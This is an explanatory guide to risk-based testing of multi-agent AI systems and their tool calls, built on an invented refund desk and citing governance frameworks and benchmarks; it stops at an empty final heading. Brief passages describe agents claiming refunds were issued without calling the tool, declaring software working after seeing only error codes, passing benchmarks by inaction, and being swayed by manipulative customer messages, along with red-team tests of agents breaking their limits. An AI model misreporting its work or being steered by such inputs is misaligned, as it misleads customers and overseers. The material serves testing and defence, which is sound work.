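# How to test multi-agent AI systems and their tool calls according to risk

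## What is being assessed when AI agents call tools and pass work to each other?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a software loop. It plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a database or a payment service, observes the result and repeats. A multi-agent system contains two or more agents whose outputs affect one another, usually because one passes a task to the next. Companies use agents to answer customers, process documents and write code. These systems can also pay people, send emails and change records, so an organisation that runs one has to test how it behaves before and after release. How much testing it needs depends on the harm it could do.

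### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats the loop as the defining feature of an agent. By that definition, a program that sends a model one prompt and prints the answer is not an agent, however good the model. The loop lets the system try something, detect that it failed and try something else. It also makes testing harder, because each step depends on what the previous one returned, so a tester can't write out the whole sequence in advance.

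The model keeps no memory of its own between steps. According to *Internals*, a comparison of agent software on a personal website, the software by default sends the model the entire conversation so far at every step: the instructions, the user's message, earlier tool calls and their results. This text is the model's context. A mistake that enters the context early therefore stays there at every later step unless the software trims it out. The loop ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call, or when the software reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds.

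### A refund desk

The following example and its figures are invented. A retailer uses AI agents to handle refunds. An orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, receives each customer's request and passes it to an intake agent, which identifies the order with the tool `look_up_order`. A policy agent then reads the retailer's rules with `read_policy`, and a payments agent refunds the customer with `issue_refund` and sends a confirmation with `send_email`.

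The desk handles 1,000 requests a day. A person must approve each of the 120 that exceed $200 before the money moves, but no one reviews the other 880 beforehand.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose a customer wants her money back for a $240 coffee machine that arrived cracked, and the run has reached the payments agent.

Before the customer writes, the retailer's developers have written a definition of `issue_refund` for the model. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, a definition includes a name, a description of when to use the function, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. The software sends this definition to the model along with the conversation. The model never receives the code behind the tool, so a vague description can cause a wrong refund even when the code is correct.

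The model then returns a structured request containing the function name `issue_refund`, the arguments (order 48213, amount 240) and an identifier for this call. No money has moved yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The retailer's software reads the request, checks the arguments, checks that this agent is allowed to make the call, and only then contacts the payment service. When the service responds, the software adds the result to the conversation under the same identifier and calls the model again. The model may then request another tool call or write its final answer.

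Because the model proposes and the software acts, a tester has to examine both whether the proposal was right and what the software did with it. If the payments agent proposes a refund on the wrong order and the software refuses, the retailer loses a few seconds. But the retailer loses $240 if the agent proposes the correct refund and the software sends it twice after a timeout.

Checking a tool call's arguments can mean checking that they match the schema or that their values are correct. OpenAI's strict mode, which it recommends leaving on, makes the model's calls match the schema. That rules out a missing order number, or an amount written as a word where the schema requires a number. It doesn't prevent a refund of $2,400 on a $240 order, because that call is well formed, so the retailer has to write its own check against the price paid. Sometimes developers can avoid having the model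 choose an argument at all. OpenAI advises them not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already knows, and gives the example of a refund function that takes no arguments because the code supplies the order number.

By default, the model also determines whether to call a tool at all, so an agent can tell a customer that her refund is on its way without ever calling `issue_refund`. Checks on arguments will not catch this failure because there are no arguments to check.

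The organisation's own software normally carries out tool calls, but Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. The operation has usually finished by the time the customer's application sees it. An organisation that uses these tools can't put its own check between the request and the action. All four of the refund desk's tools run in the retailer's software.

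### What the surrounding software decides

Few organisations need to write the loop from scratch, because current orchestration frameworks such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, Microsoft's Agent Framework, LangGraph and CrewAI supply it. These frameworks route work between agents, keep the state of each run, execute tool calls, and pause or resume runs. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, on each pass the company's framework calls the current agent's model, inspects the output, executes any tool calls, and switches to another agent if the model has handed the task over.

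At the refund desk, the framework holds the order record while the policy agent works. It retries a lookup that timed out, withholds `issue_refund` from the intake agent, pauses any refund above $200 until a person answers, and logs all of this. Much of this behaviour depends on settings that the retailer's developers chose. OpenAI, for example, leaves storage and approvals to the application that uses its SDK, so a framework with an approval feature won't necessarily hold a particular refund for approval.

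The model still has to judge which tool to call and with what arguments, what to write when it passes a task on, and when the task is finished.

Frameworks also differ in what they show the next agent at a handoff, when one agent passes a task and its context to another. *Internals* reports that a handoff in OpenAI's SDK is itself a special tool call, and that the receiving agent sees the whole conversation so far by default. CrewAI inserts the text output of one task into the context of the next. LangGraph passes along a shared record, and can save it at every step so that a run can resume after a crash. These defaults may change between versions, but the difference matters for testing. With the same model and the same prompts, a payments agent might see the customer's original message under one framework and only another agent's summary of it under another. If the original message contains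 a sentence such as "the manager already agreed to pay me double", the payments agent may well behave differently under the two frameworks.

Developers can arrange agents in three main ways. They can write the order of work into the code as a fixed workflow, have an orchestrator choose which subordinate agent works next, or let peers exchange messages so that the order emerges from the conversation. Microsoft offers versions of all three. Agents can work in sequence or in parallel, transfer control to each other, share a group chat, or follow a pattern called Magentic. In Magentic, the developer supplies a goal, a manager agent and some specialists, and the manager decides how the team should work, according to Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

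The choice between a fixed workflow and an orchestrator changes how much there is to test. A fixed workflow that runs intake, policy and payments in that order has one route. If an orchestrator can make up to five handoffs among those three agents, in any order and with repeats, there are 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 possible routes. Most of them make no sense, such as starting with payments, but the model can still take them unless the software forbids them. The refund desk uses an orchestrator, so it has this problem.

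Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in 2026 and found that customer-facing systems were tightly constrained. A router might direct a query to a specialist agent, often with only one agent active at a time and the original context passed on in full. Because they consulted only selected firms, their findings don't show how common looser arrangements are elsewhere.

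Agents can reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, which *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Anthropic) defines as an open standard for secure two-way connections between data sources and AI-powered tools. In the version released on 28 July 2026, every request over the web carries the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorise or refuse the call without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The refund desk's gateway could refuse `issue_refund` to every agent except the payments agent. The $200 rule needs a check that reads the call's arguments, because the tool's name doesn't include the refund amount.

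### What one run looks like

A trace is the ordered record of a run. For the cracked coffee machine, a shortened trace might read as follows.

| Step | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Hands the customer's message to the intake agent |
| 2 | Intake agent | Calls `look_up_order` for order 48213. Result: coffee machine, $240, delivered nine days ago |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Hands the message and the order record to the policy agent |
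| 4 | Policy agent | Calls `read_policy` for damaged goods. Result: full refund within 30 days of delivery |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Hands the finding "full refund allowed" to the payments agent |
| 6 | Payments agent | Calls `issue_refund` for order 48213, $240 |
| 7 | Framework | Pauses the run because the amount exceeds $200 |
| 8 | Human reviewer | Approves the refund |
| 9 | Framework | Executes the refund. Result: confirmation number |
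| 10 | Payments agent | Calls `send_email`. Result: sent. The run ends |

This run contains four tool calls, three handoffs and one approval. If every request followed the same route, the desk would make 4,000 tool calls and 3,000 handoffs a day, and people would approve 120 of those calls, or 3 per cent.

At step 5, the payments agent receives the policy agent's finding without the policy itself. If the policy agent had misread the 30 days as 13, the payments agent could not have checked the finding. The reviewer at step 8 might catch the mistake if the review screen shows the policy text. If it shows only an order number and an amount, the reviewer can't check the finding either.

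### Why the whole system is the thing to test

A refund desk can be unsound even if its model reads refund policies well when tested. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues therefore conclude that testers should assemble all the agents, configured as they will be in deployment, and let them interact over several rounds in a controlled environment.

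The refund desk shows why. Suppose the definition of `issue_refund` doesn't mention that the payment service counts in cents. For a $240 refund, the model writes 240 and the service pays $2.40, though every component has met its own specification. Or suppose a customer asks for a $240 refund in two halves. The payments agent issues two refunds of $120, and no reviewer sees either because neither exceeds $200. A test of the model alone would miss this fault, which lies in a rule that checks each call separately. Permissions matter just as much. If an intake agent's model misreads one message in a hundred, the errors are a nuisance when the agent can only look up orders, but they can cost money when it can also issue refunds.

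So the retailer has to assess the configured system: the exact model versions, the prompts, the tools and their definitions, the permissions, the orchestration framework and its settings, and the human reviewers and what they see on their screens. Changing any of these creates a different system, and the old test results apply only as far as someone can argue that the change doesn't matter.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that this makes testing harder. The number of possible system states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and the same starting point doesn't always lead to the same outcome, so testers have to repeat runs. It can also be hard to tell where the system ends. If a customer sends her own AI agent to argue for the refund, the desk is interacting with an agent that the retailer neither configured nor controls. The retailer can't include every such agent in its tests,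 but it can include some messages of the kind they write.

Tests of single components are still worth running first because they take few resources and locate faults quickly. A model that mixes up order numbers on its own will probably do so in the full system too. A model that passes these tests still has to be tested in the full system, where the tasks are harder.

### Five things the retailer wants to know

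The retailer wants the desk to be predictable, meaning that staff can predict before release which kinds of request it will get wrong and roughly how often, and the live results match those predictions. A desk that fails on 2 per cent of requests, all of them orders paid partly by gift card, is easier to manage than one that fails on a random 1 per cent, because staff can send the gift-card orders to a person.

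Consistency means that if the cracked coffee machine comes in ten times with the same facts, the desk reaches the same refund each time, by much the same route and at much the same cost. The retailer has to measure correctness separately, because a desk could consistently refuse every valid claim.

The desk is traceable if staff can start from any payment and work back to the agent that requested it, the order and policy text that the agents read, and the person or rule that authorised it. Explainability also requires that when the desk says it refused a claim because the 30 days had passed, this is what caused the refusal. The trace can prove that the policy agent called `read_policy`, but not that the text affected the outcome.

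The desk is stoppable if a person can block a refund before it goes out, suspend the payments agent while the rest of the desk keeps working, and recover money that went to the wrong customer. The four tools differ a good deal in how easily their effects can be undone. Looking up an order changes nothing, and a mistaken refund may be recoverable with effort. If `send_email` wrongly tells a customer that she is getting $240, the retailer can't take the email back and can only send a correction.

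## How much testing does a deployment need?

The retailer has little reason to test `look_up_order` and `send_email` equally hard, because staff can undo the effects of some of the refund desk's tools more easily than others. It uses a risk assessment to decide how hard to test each one. The retailer lists the actions the system can take and judges how severe each failure would be, whether staff could reverse it and how likely it is. It then cuts back the system's permissions before setting the depth of testing and the pass marks. It must do all of this before running any tests, because a team that already knows its system scored 97 per cent will find reasons to accept that score.

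Much of this procedure follows the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 and version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 adds systemic and multi-agent risks, such as two agents interpreting the same request differently and working towards different goals. It also adds system complexity and the use of outside suppliers' agents to the factors that raise a risk rating, and gives new advice on choosing controls, reviewing changes, and checking whether human approvers are still paying attention. An update on 5 June added a case study from the drug company MSD.

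### Listing what can go wrong

IMDA assesses risk by impact and likelihood. Impact depends on how much error the business process can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and how easily people can reverse its actions. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and the system, and exposure to untrusted material such as web pages. It also rises when an outside supplier runs the agent and the organisation can't see much of how it works.

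The retailer should build its list from the agents' permissions rather than their job descriptions. The payments agent's job is to refund customers who are owed money, but its permission to send money also allows it to refund the wrong customer, refund the right one twice, or refund several hundred people in a few minutes. Here are four entries from the desk's list, with invented figures.

| Failure | Cost each time | Can staff reverse it? | Expected frequency | Average per day |
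|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund under $200 | $60 | Sometimes | 10 a day | $600 |
| Email promising a refund that isn't due | $20 in goodwill credit | No | 3 a day | $60 |
| Email giving one customer's address to another | $5,000 | No | Once in 200 days | $25 |
| Batch of duplicate refunds | $50,000 | Partly | Once in two years | $68 |

The desk handles 1,000 requests a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, so it makes 10 wrong refunds of $60, which cost $600 a day. The batch error could happen if the payment service goes down and the orchestration framework loses its record of which refunds went through. When the service recovers, the framework sends 833 refunds of $60 a second time. That costs about $50,000, or $68 a day when averaged over two years.

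The 1 per cent is more reliable than the "once in two years". The retailer could measure the 1 per cent in a small pilot, or take it from the records of the clerks who did the work before. "Once in two years" is a guess about something that has never happened at this desk. If that guess could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the true average could be anywhere from $14 to $342 a day.

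### Why a severe failure needs a limit of its own

The $60 refunds cost an average of $219,000 a year and the batch error $25,000, so by that measure the refunds are the bigger problem. The average is a good guide to what a repair is worth. If better prompts would cut wrong refunds from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, the retailer would save $120 a day, or $43,800 a year, and could compare that with the developers' bill.

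The average daily cost of failures is a poor guide to whether the desk should go live. A new version might cut wrong refunds to 0.8 per cent but retry payments in a way that makes the batch error twice as likely, so that it happens once a year. The combined cost of the two failures would fall from $668 to $617 a day. A single score would show an improvement, even though the chance of losing $50,000 in an afternoon had doubled.

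The retailer can budget for $600 a day, and staff see these errors every morning and can trace them to a cause. The $50,000 goes out all at once, perhaps in a month when the shop can't spare it, and staff then have to ask 833 people to give money back. A chain with a billion dollars in sales might reasonably treat this as one more average cost. But some harms can't be converted into money, whatever the company's size. The table assigns $5,000 to a disclosed address, but the harm can include a woman's violent former partner learning where she lives, and handling any number of coffee machines correctly doesn't offset that.

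The same problem affects the scores that developers publish for their agents. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), researchers told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that standard accuracy measures count all failures equally. Such a measure can't distinguish a mostly safe agent from one whose rare failures cause irreversible harm. The researchers recommend writing down the rules an agent must not break, then measuring how often it breaks them and, separately, how bad the consequences are.

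The retailer therefore sets a budget for ordinary errors, plus fixed limits that savings elsewhere cannot offset. The desk may lose up to $600 a day on wrong refunds. No single fault may cost more than $5,000 before a person notices it, and the desk may never send one customer's address to another customer.

### Cutting permissions before testing

Making a failure impossible often takes less work than testing how often it happens. IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, and prefers limits that the software enforces over instructions in a prompt. An agent that has access to a tool may use it even when instructed not to.

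The retailer's developers could start by removing customers' home addresses from what `look_up_order` returns, since none of the agents at the refund desk needs one to decide a refund. An agent that never receives the address can't email it to anyone. IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. The agent works with anonymous employee references and never receives salaries or bank details. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything above it.

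A ceiling would also help with the batch error. The 880 requests a day that no one reviews average $60 (again an invented figure), so granting all of them would pay out $52,800 a day, or $2,200 an hour. If the software suspends unapproved refunds once $5,000 has gone out within an hour, ordinary refunds can continue even at twice the usual rate. The worst case for the batch error drops from $50,000 to $5,000, and its average cost drops to about $7 a day. However, a busy day after Christmas may trip the ceiling when nothing is wrong, so someone has to be available to lift it.

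The retailer can also apply the $200 approval rule to the total refunded on an order instead of to each refund, so that two $120 refunds on the same order can't bypass the reviewer.

The retailer repeats the assessment after these changes because the list is now different. IMDA acknowledges that some risk always remains, and each organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

### Fixing the depth of testing and the pass marks

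The business software company Dayos sorted internal IT requests by risk before letting an agent handle them. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now resolves the low-risk 60 per cent by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, such as diagnosing failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

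Dayos's account gives the savings on software licences but no error rate, so it is evidence that a company can run such a scheme, but not that the scheme sorts requests correctly. Dayos classes access requests as fully reversible, which looks doubtful. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but the recipient will still know whatever he read in the meantime. An assessor should therefore ask whether staff can reverse an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

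Dayos used its scores to decide how much freedom to give the agent. The same scores can determine how much to test for each failure. The retailer's plan might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Failure | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund under $200 | 2,000 past requests with known answers | At most 20 wrong |
| More than $200 refunded on an order without approval | 500 attempts, including split claims and pushy customers | None succeeds |
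| Batch of duplicate refunds | 50 simulated outages of the payment service | Software suspends refunds by $5,000 every time |
| Email containing another customer's details | 500 attempts to extract them | None succeeds |

Lookups get only ordinary software tests, because a wrong lookup does harm only if it leads to a refund or an email, and the other tests cover refunds and emails.

Each pass mark needs a reason that doesn't depend on the test results. The 1 per cent allowance for wrong refunds might match the human clerks' error rate. The pass marks of zero failures come from the ceilings, and a single failure blocks the release. Zero failures in 500 attempts means the failure rate is probably low, but it could still be above zero.

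The pass mark should also depend on whether anyone checks the agent's work before it takes effect. Princeton University's researchers say that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone. They expect autonomous work in critical infrastructure to require 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. On the refund desk's 1,000 requests a day, 99.9 per cent would mean one failure a day and 99.999 per cent one every hundred days. A refund desk doesn't need to meet the standards of a power station, but the range shows that "reliable" can describe very different failure rates.

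The researchers cite IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, as a model. Under this standard, the worse the consequences of a dangerous failure, the more rigorous the development must be and the lower the permitted probability of failure. A retailer can apply that principle without the standard's detailed procedures, but not with the same precision, because nobody has decades of failure records for a language model as engineers do for a pressure valve.

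Testing can also concentrate on one serious risk. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, identified data leakage as a key risk of its internal agents and had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test for it. An agent could score very well on accuracy and still do badly on this test. According to IMDA, Knovel combined seven user accounts with four areas of company data. It logged in as users with restricted access and asked a series of indirect questions to try to get figures they weren't allowed to see. It then compared the answers with those that authorised users received.

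Someone who didn't build the desk should sign and date the pass marks. If the desk fails, the retailer repairs it or narrows its permissions, then tests it again on cases the developers haven't seen. If a failed test shows that a mark was badly chosen, the retailer may change it, but should record why, so that the next person can judge whether the change was made for the customers' benefit or to meet the launch date.

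The assessment also goes out of date. IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes such as refined prompts, a full review for a new model or more autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. Treating prompt changes as minor is risky at the refund desk. If a developer edits one line in the definition of `issue_refund` and drops the note that amounts are in cents, every refund is wrong by a factor of a hundred. It would be safer to sort changes by the damage the changed part could do, however small the edit.

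### Who governs the agents on the other side?

So far the retailer has assessed agents that it controls. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues at the research organisation Gradient Institute sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. In an open environment, agents interact with no common authority over them.

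The tiers determine which agents the retailer can test and whose behaviour it can change. Each tier also has all the risk factors of the tier before it. A risk factor is a condition that makes failure more likely, but a system can have several and still work well. The table below lists the main risk factors.

| Tier | Main risk factors that enter here |
|---|---|
| Singular governance | Agents pass work on in free text. No agent checks the final result against the original task. Agents share a model and its blind spots, or defer to one another. One agent assumes that another's request is authorised. Agents act faster than people can review. |
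| Federated governance | Organisations use the same word for different things. Their interests partly conflict. Many agents make the same decision at once. No organisation can look inside another's agents, or reverse alone what has crossed the boundary. |
| Open environment | No one vouches for an unknown agent. Long-running agents accumulate resources and information. Agents can alter the registries and marketplaces that others rely on. No one can impose identities or shutdown on everybody. |

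The retailer designed its desk for singular governance, and several of the factors in that row already apply. The payments agent receives "full refund allowed" as free text and assumes that the orchestrator had the authority to ask. For each factor, the retailer can either raise its estimate of likelihood and add tests, or remove the factor. If the policy agent had to fill in a form with the rule, the delivery date and the permitted amount, the software could check the entries before any payment, and the retailer would need fewer tests of how the payments agent reads prose.

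If the customer with the cracked coffee machine sends her own AI agent, the desk no longer belongs in this tier, even though the retailer hasn't changed any code. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may place this kind of system in the wrong tier. If she has logged in and accepted terms for the use of agents, and the retailer can rely on her to keep to them, the desk is under federated governance. Otherwise, it operates in an open environment.

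The retailer often won't know which case it faces. Customers don't have to declare their agents, and an agent can use the web page meant for people. Tests for proving a visitor is human are becoming less effective as agents learn to pass them. A retailer with a public refund desk should therefore plan for the open environment from the start, even if most customers still type their own complaints.

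This changes the likelihoods in the assessment. A customer whose claim fails might try again once or twice, but her agent can reword the claim fifty times in an evening. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of winning an undeserved refund, fifty attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of winning at least one. Real attempts are less independent, since a claim that fails for a plain reason will mostly keep failing. But the retailer can remove most of the problem by allowing one automatic decision per order and sending any further attempt to a person.

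Reid and colleagues say that organisations dealing with unknown agents can either restrict their own agent tightly or rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation, for which the shared infrastructure is still largely immature. They list refund disputes among the uses that suit tight restriction. The retailer can then have testers play a hostile customer's agent, and also play the retailer's own model and try to break out of its limits. For example, a tester playing the payments agent requests a $2,400 refund on a $240 order, or calls `issue_refund` a thousand times, to see whether the software stops her. Because the testers assume the worst about the model, a pass remains valid after the retailer changes models, provided the software and permissions stay the same.

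Under federated governance, the organisations could also agree to test their agents together. If they don't, the retailer can build imitations of the customers' agents, but the results will only be as reliable as its assumptions about how other people build their agents.

### Agents whose possible actions nobody can list

The refund desk has four tools, so the retailer can list the desk's activities. No one can do this for a general-purpose agent that answers email, edits documents, books travel and writes code. Reid and colleagues explain that conventional risk management requires an assessor to list a system's activities before approving it. Many general-purpose agents never leave the experimental phase because assessors won't approve them without that list.

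Most organisations respond by restricting the agent until an ordinary assessment can cover it. The Bank of Singapore did this with agents that help to establish where a client's wealth came from. According to IMDA, the agents extract figures from documents, draft a memo and check it, but they can't start work on their own or make decisions. One objection is that the organisation pays for general capabilities it then doesn't use. Reid and colleagues note that restriction confines agents to narrow, procedural tasks, and perhaps the most valuable uses lie elsewhere.

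Another option is to approve individual plans instead of agents. The agent proposes what it will do, and a person or an automatic rule checks that plan, so no one has to anticipate everything the agent might attempt. But reviewers may have too much to read. If the refund desk had to submit a plan for each of its 1,000 daily requests and each took two minutes to read, the retailer would need 33 hours of reading a day. Plans also change as circumstances change, and IMDA lists drift from an earlier plan among the known faults. Plan approval makes more sense for a few large jobs, such as moving a database, where half an hour of a specialist's time is easy to justify and the agent can stop and ask again if the plan no longer fits.

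An organisation can also start an agent with narrow permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did something close to this with coding agents, according to IMDA. From October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, for low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. It is now extending access to developers in other agencies, and later to contractors, while adding approved tools step by step.

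A good record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an apprentice. An apprentice who does damage can lose her job, while an agent, as Reid and colleagues point out, is not answerable for its actions. The apprentice also stays the same person, whereas an agent's record describes the old model once the supplier releases a new one. Princeton University researchers found that newer models are not always more reliable. A good record can also miss rare disasters. If the batch error occurs at random once in two years on average, a desk that carries the full risk still has a 78 per cent chance of six clean months.

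Much of the dispute depends on whether an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. Nobody can foresee every path a refund request might take, but the retailer can state the worst harm each tool could cause, and that may be enough for approval. This reasoning fails for an agent whose only tool is a web browser, because the browser can reach anything its user can. The organisation then has to set limits around the agent, such as a separate login, a payment card with $500 on it and a short list of permitted sites. If it can set such limits, gradual widening looks like the best of the proposals, because each new permission gets its own assessment; otherwise, the assessors who refuse to sign have a reasonable objection.

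### What is binding and what is voluntary

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but most of its testing duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or in judging creditworthiness. Handling refunds for household goods is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the retailer's desk would probably fall outside these duties even if it served European customers. Six articles matter most for testing, records and control.

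| Article | Duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 9 | The provider manages risks throughout the system's life and tests it against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand |
| 12 | The system records events automatically |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override it and stop it |
| 15 | The system reaches an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently |
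| 19 | The provider keeps the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The organisation using the system follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee it, monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months |

A company that builds a high-risk system for its own use has the duties of both provider and user. Article 9 makes setting pass marks in advance a legal requirement, not just advice.

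The EU has postponed most of these duties, so older compliance plans that give August 2026 as the date are no longer correct. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

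In the United States, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects it to cover security, the identity and permissions of agents, how agents from different suppliers work together, and testing. None of this is binding regulation, but Pillsbury adds that NIST's publications often influence what buyers and supervisors demand, especially in finance, so a supplier's next contract may require it to follow a voluntary standard.

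NIST is also planning control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as fully specified sets of cybersecurity controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue. One overlay would cover single-agent systems and another would cover multi-agent systems such as the refund desk. In August 2026 NIST's project page still listed both as proposed use cases. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. The overlays concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they could help the retailer keep an intruder out of `issue_refund` but not decide whether a refund was correct.

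AIUC-1 is a private certification standard for AI agents. Reid and colleagues note that it makes a log of the full chain of an agent's actions mandatory, though only for companies that want the certificate. A customer or insurer may insist on the certificate, but it doesn't replace any legal duty, and the retailer still has to choose the pass marks for its own refund tests.

The law on what a business tells its customers applies even where no AI standard does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information that its chatbot had given a passenger. That decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a retailer whose agent emails a customer that she will get $240 might have to pay it. The retailer's assessment should therefore count each such failure as $240 instead of the $20 goodwill credit. At three such emails a day, the average daily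 cost rises from $60 to $720, which makes this failure the most expensive on the list.

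## How is tool calling tested?

The retailer's test plan allows 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 past requests, so someone has to decide what makes a run wrong. A tool call can fail in several ways, and a test that checks for only one will pass runs that fail in other ways.

### What can go wrong with a tool call

| Question | Failure at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| Did the task need a tool? | A customer asks how long refunds take, and the payments agent issues one |
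| Did the agent choose the right tool? | The policy agent needs the return period but calls `look_up_order`, which contains no rules |
| Do the arguments fit the schema? | The amount is "two hundred and forty" instead of 240 |
| Are the arguments correct? | The agent refunds order 48231 instead of 48213 |
| Did the calls come in the right order? | `send_email` confirms the refund before `issue_refund` has succeeded |
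| Did the agent have permission? | The agent refunds $240 without a reviewer's approval |
| Did the world end in the right state? | Every call was right, but the payment service timed out and the customer has no money |

The mistaken refund on order 48231 is hard to catch. The call is well formed, the order exists, and the payments agent is allowed to use the tool. If that order also cost $240, the check against the price paid won't stop the refund, and a reviewer who sees only an order number and an amount has no reason to refuse it. Someone has to compare the order number with what the customer wrote to detect the error.

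*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists several such mistakes that agents made in tests with a simulated airline. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100, and another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models in the same setting for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of rule violation.

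### Matching the call against a reference

The simplest way to score a call is to write down the correct call in advance. For the cracked coffee machine, the tester records the tool `issue_refund` with order 48213 and amount 240, and a program compares the model's request with that record. No payment service has to run, so the program can check thousands of calls in minutes.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used benchmark that began with this kind of matching. Its software splits each request into a function name and arguments before comparing them, so spacing doesn't matter. BFCL now covers much more than single calls. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, version 4 gives 40 per cent of the overall score to tasks such as web search and memory, 30 per cent to conversations of several turns, and 20 per cent to "live" and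 "non-live" function calls combined. The last 10 per cent tests irrelevance, meaning whether a model refrains from calling a function when none of the supplied functions would help. A model could fail every irrelevance question and still score 90, so the retailer should check that figure separately.

In October 2026, LLM Reference listed 56 model variants with scores from 7.2 to 77.5 per cent. It did not record the evaluator or the test software for the top entry, so small differences between models on the list mean little.

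Matching calls against a reference fails good runs when more than one call is right. Suppose `look_up_order` accepts either an order number or an email address, and the reference uses the number. An agent that uses the address finds the same order, but the program marks the call wrong. Matching can also pass bad runs. An amount of 240 matches the reference even if the payment service counts in cents and pays the customer $2.40 instead of $240.

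### Executing the call and checking the result

The tester can catch the cents error by running the call on a test copy of the payment service and checking that the response reports a refund of $240. The lookup by email address passes under this method because it returns the right order.

But a refund on the wrong order returns a confirmation number too. The response proves only that the service accepted the request.

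An error message can also be the correct result. InfoQ (2026) reports on a benchmark from the payment company Stripe in which some agents working on payment software sent invalid inputs, received the correct error code, and concluded that the software worked. They had confirmed only that the service rejects invalid requests. The retailer should therefore pair each request that should fail with one that should succeed.

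### Comparing the final database with the required one

Sierra's tau-bench tests whole conversations. A language model plays the customer, and the agent must follow a written policy while it uses tools to read and change a database. A program then compares the final database with the expected state, and can also check the agent's messages for required information. The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *CAST* (2026). The airline database has 2,000 reservations, and 6 of the agent's 13 tools can change records. This method would catch the refund on order 48231, because the database would show the money against the wrong order.

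Later versions added a telecom company and a bank. The telecom company's customers have their own tools, which the agent must help them use. Sierra gave the bank 698 documents, and a task requires information from 18.6 of them on average. Barres, who works on the benchmark, says the version with the bank, tau3-bench, was released in March 2026. It also tests voice agents, which Sierra reports had reached 67 per cent by April, compared with about 85 per cent for the best text agents.

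*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), published in October, gives more recent text scores. On the English tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.3 per cent in airline, 81.3 in retail and 85.1 in telecom. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.7, 88.9 and 98.5, in the same order. On the Japanese version that Yano and colleagues built, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.7, 84.5 and 99.4.

Comparing end states can reward an agent for doing nothing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asked to return two orders. The agent transferred her to a person without calling the return tool, and passed because the correct end state was an unchanged database. Suppose 600 (an invented figure) of the retailer's 2,000 past requests were claims that the desk should refuse. An agent that never called a tool would score 30 per cent if the program checked only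 the refunds.

The comparison also misses anything outside the database. If the payments agent emails a customer that she will get a $240 refund and then correctly refuses it, the order records will be correct even though the email was wrong. The retailer's test system therefore also has to save outgoing emails. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks the conversation and lists forbidden changes for each task, so an agent fails if it refunds the right order but also alters another one.

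### When the answer key is wrong

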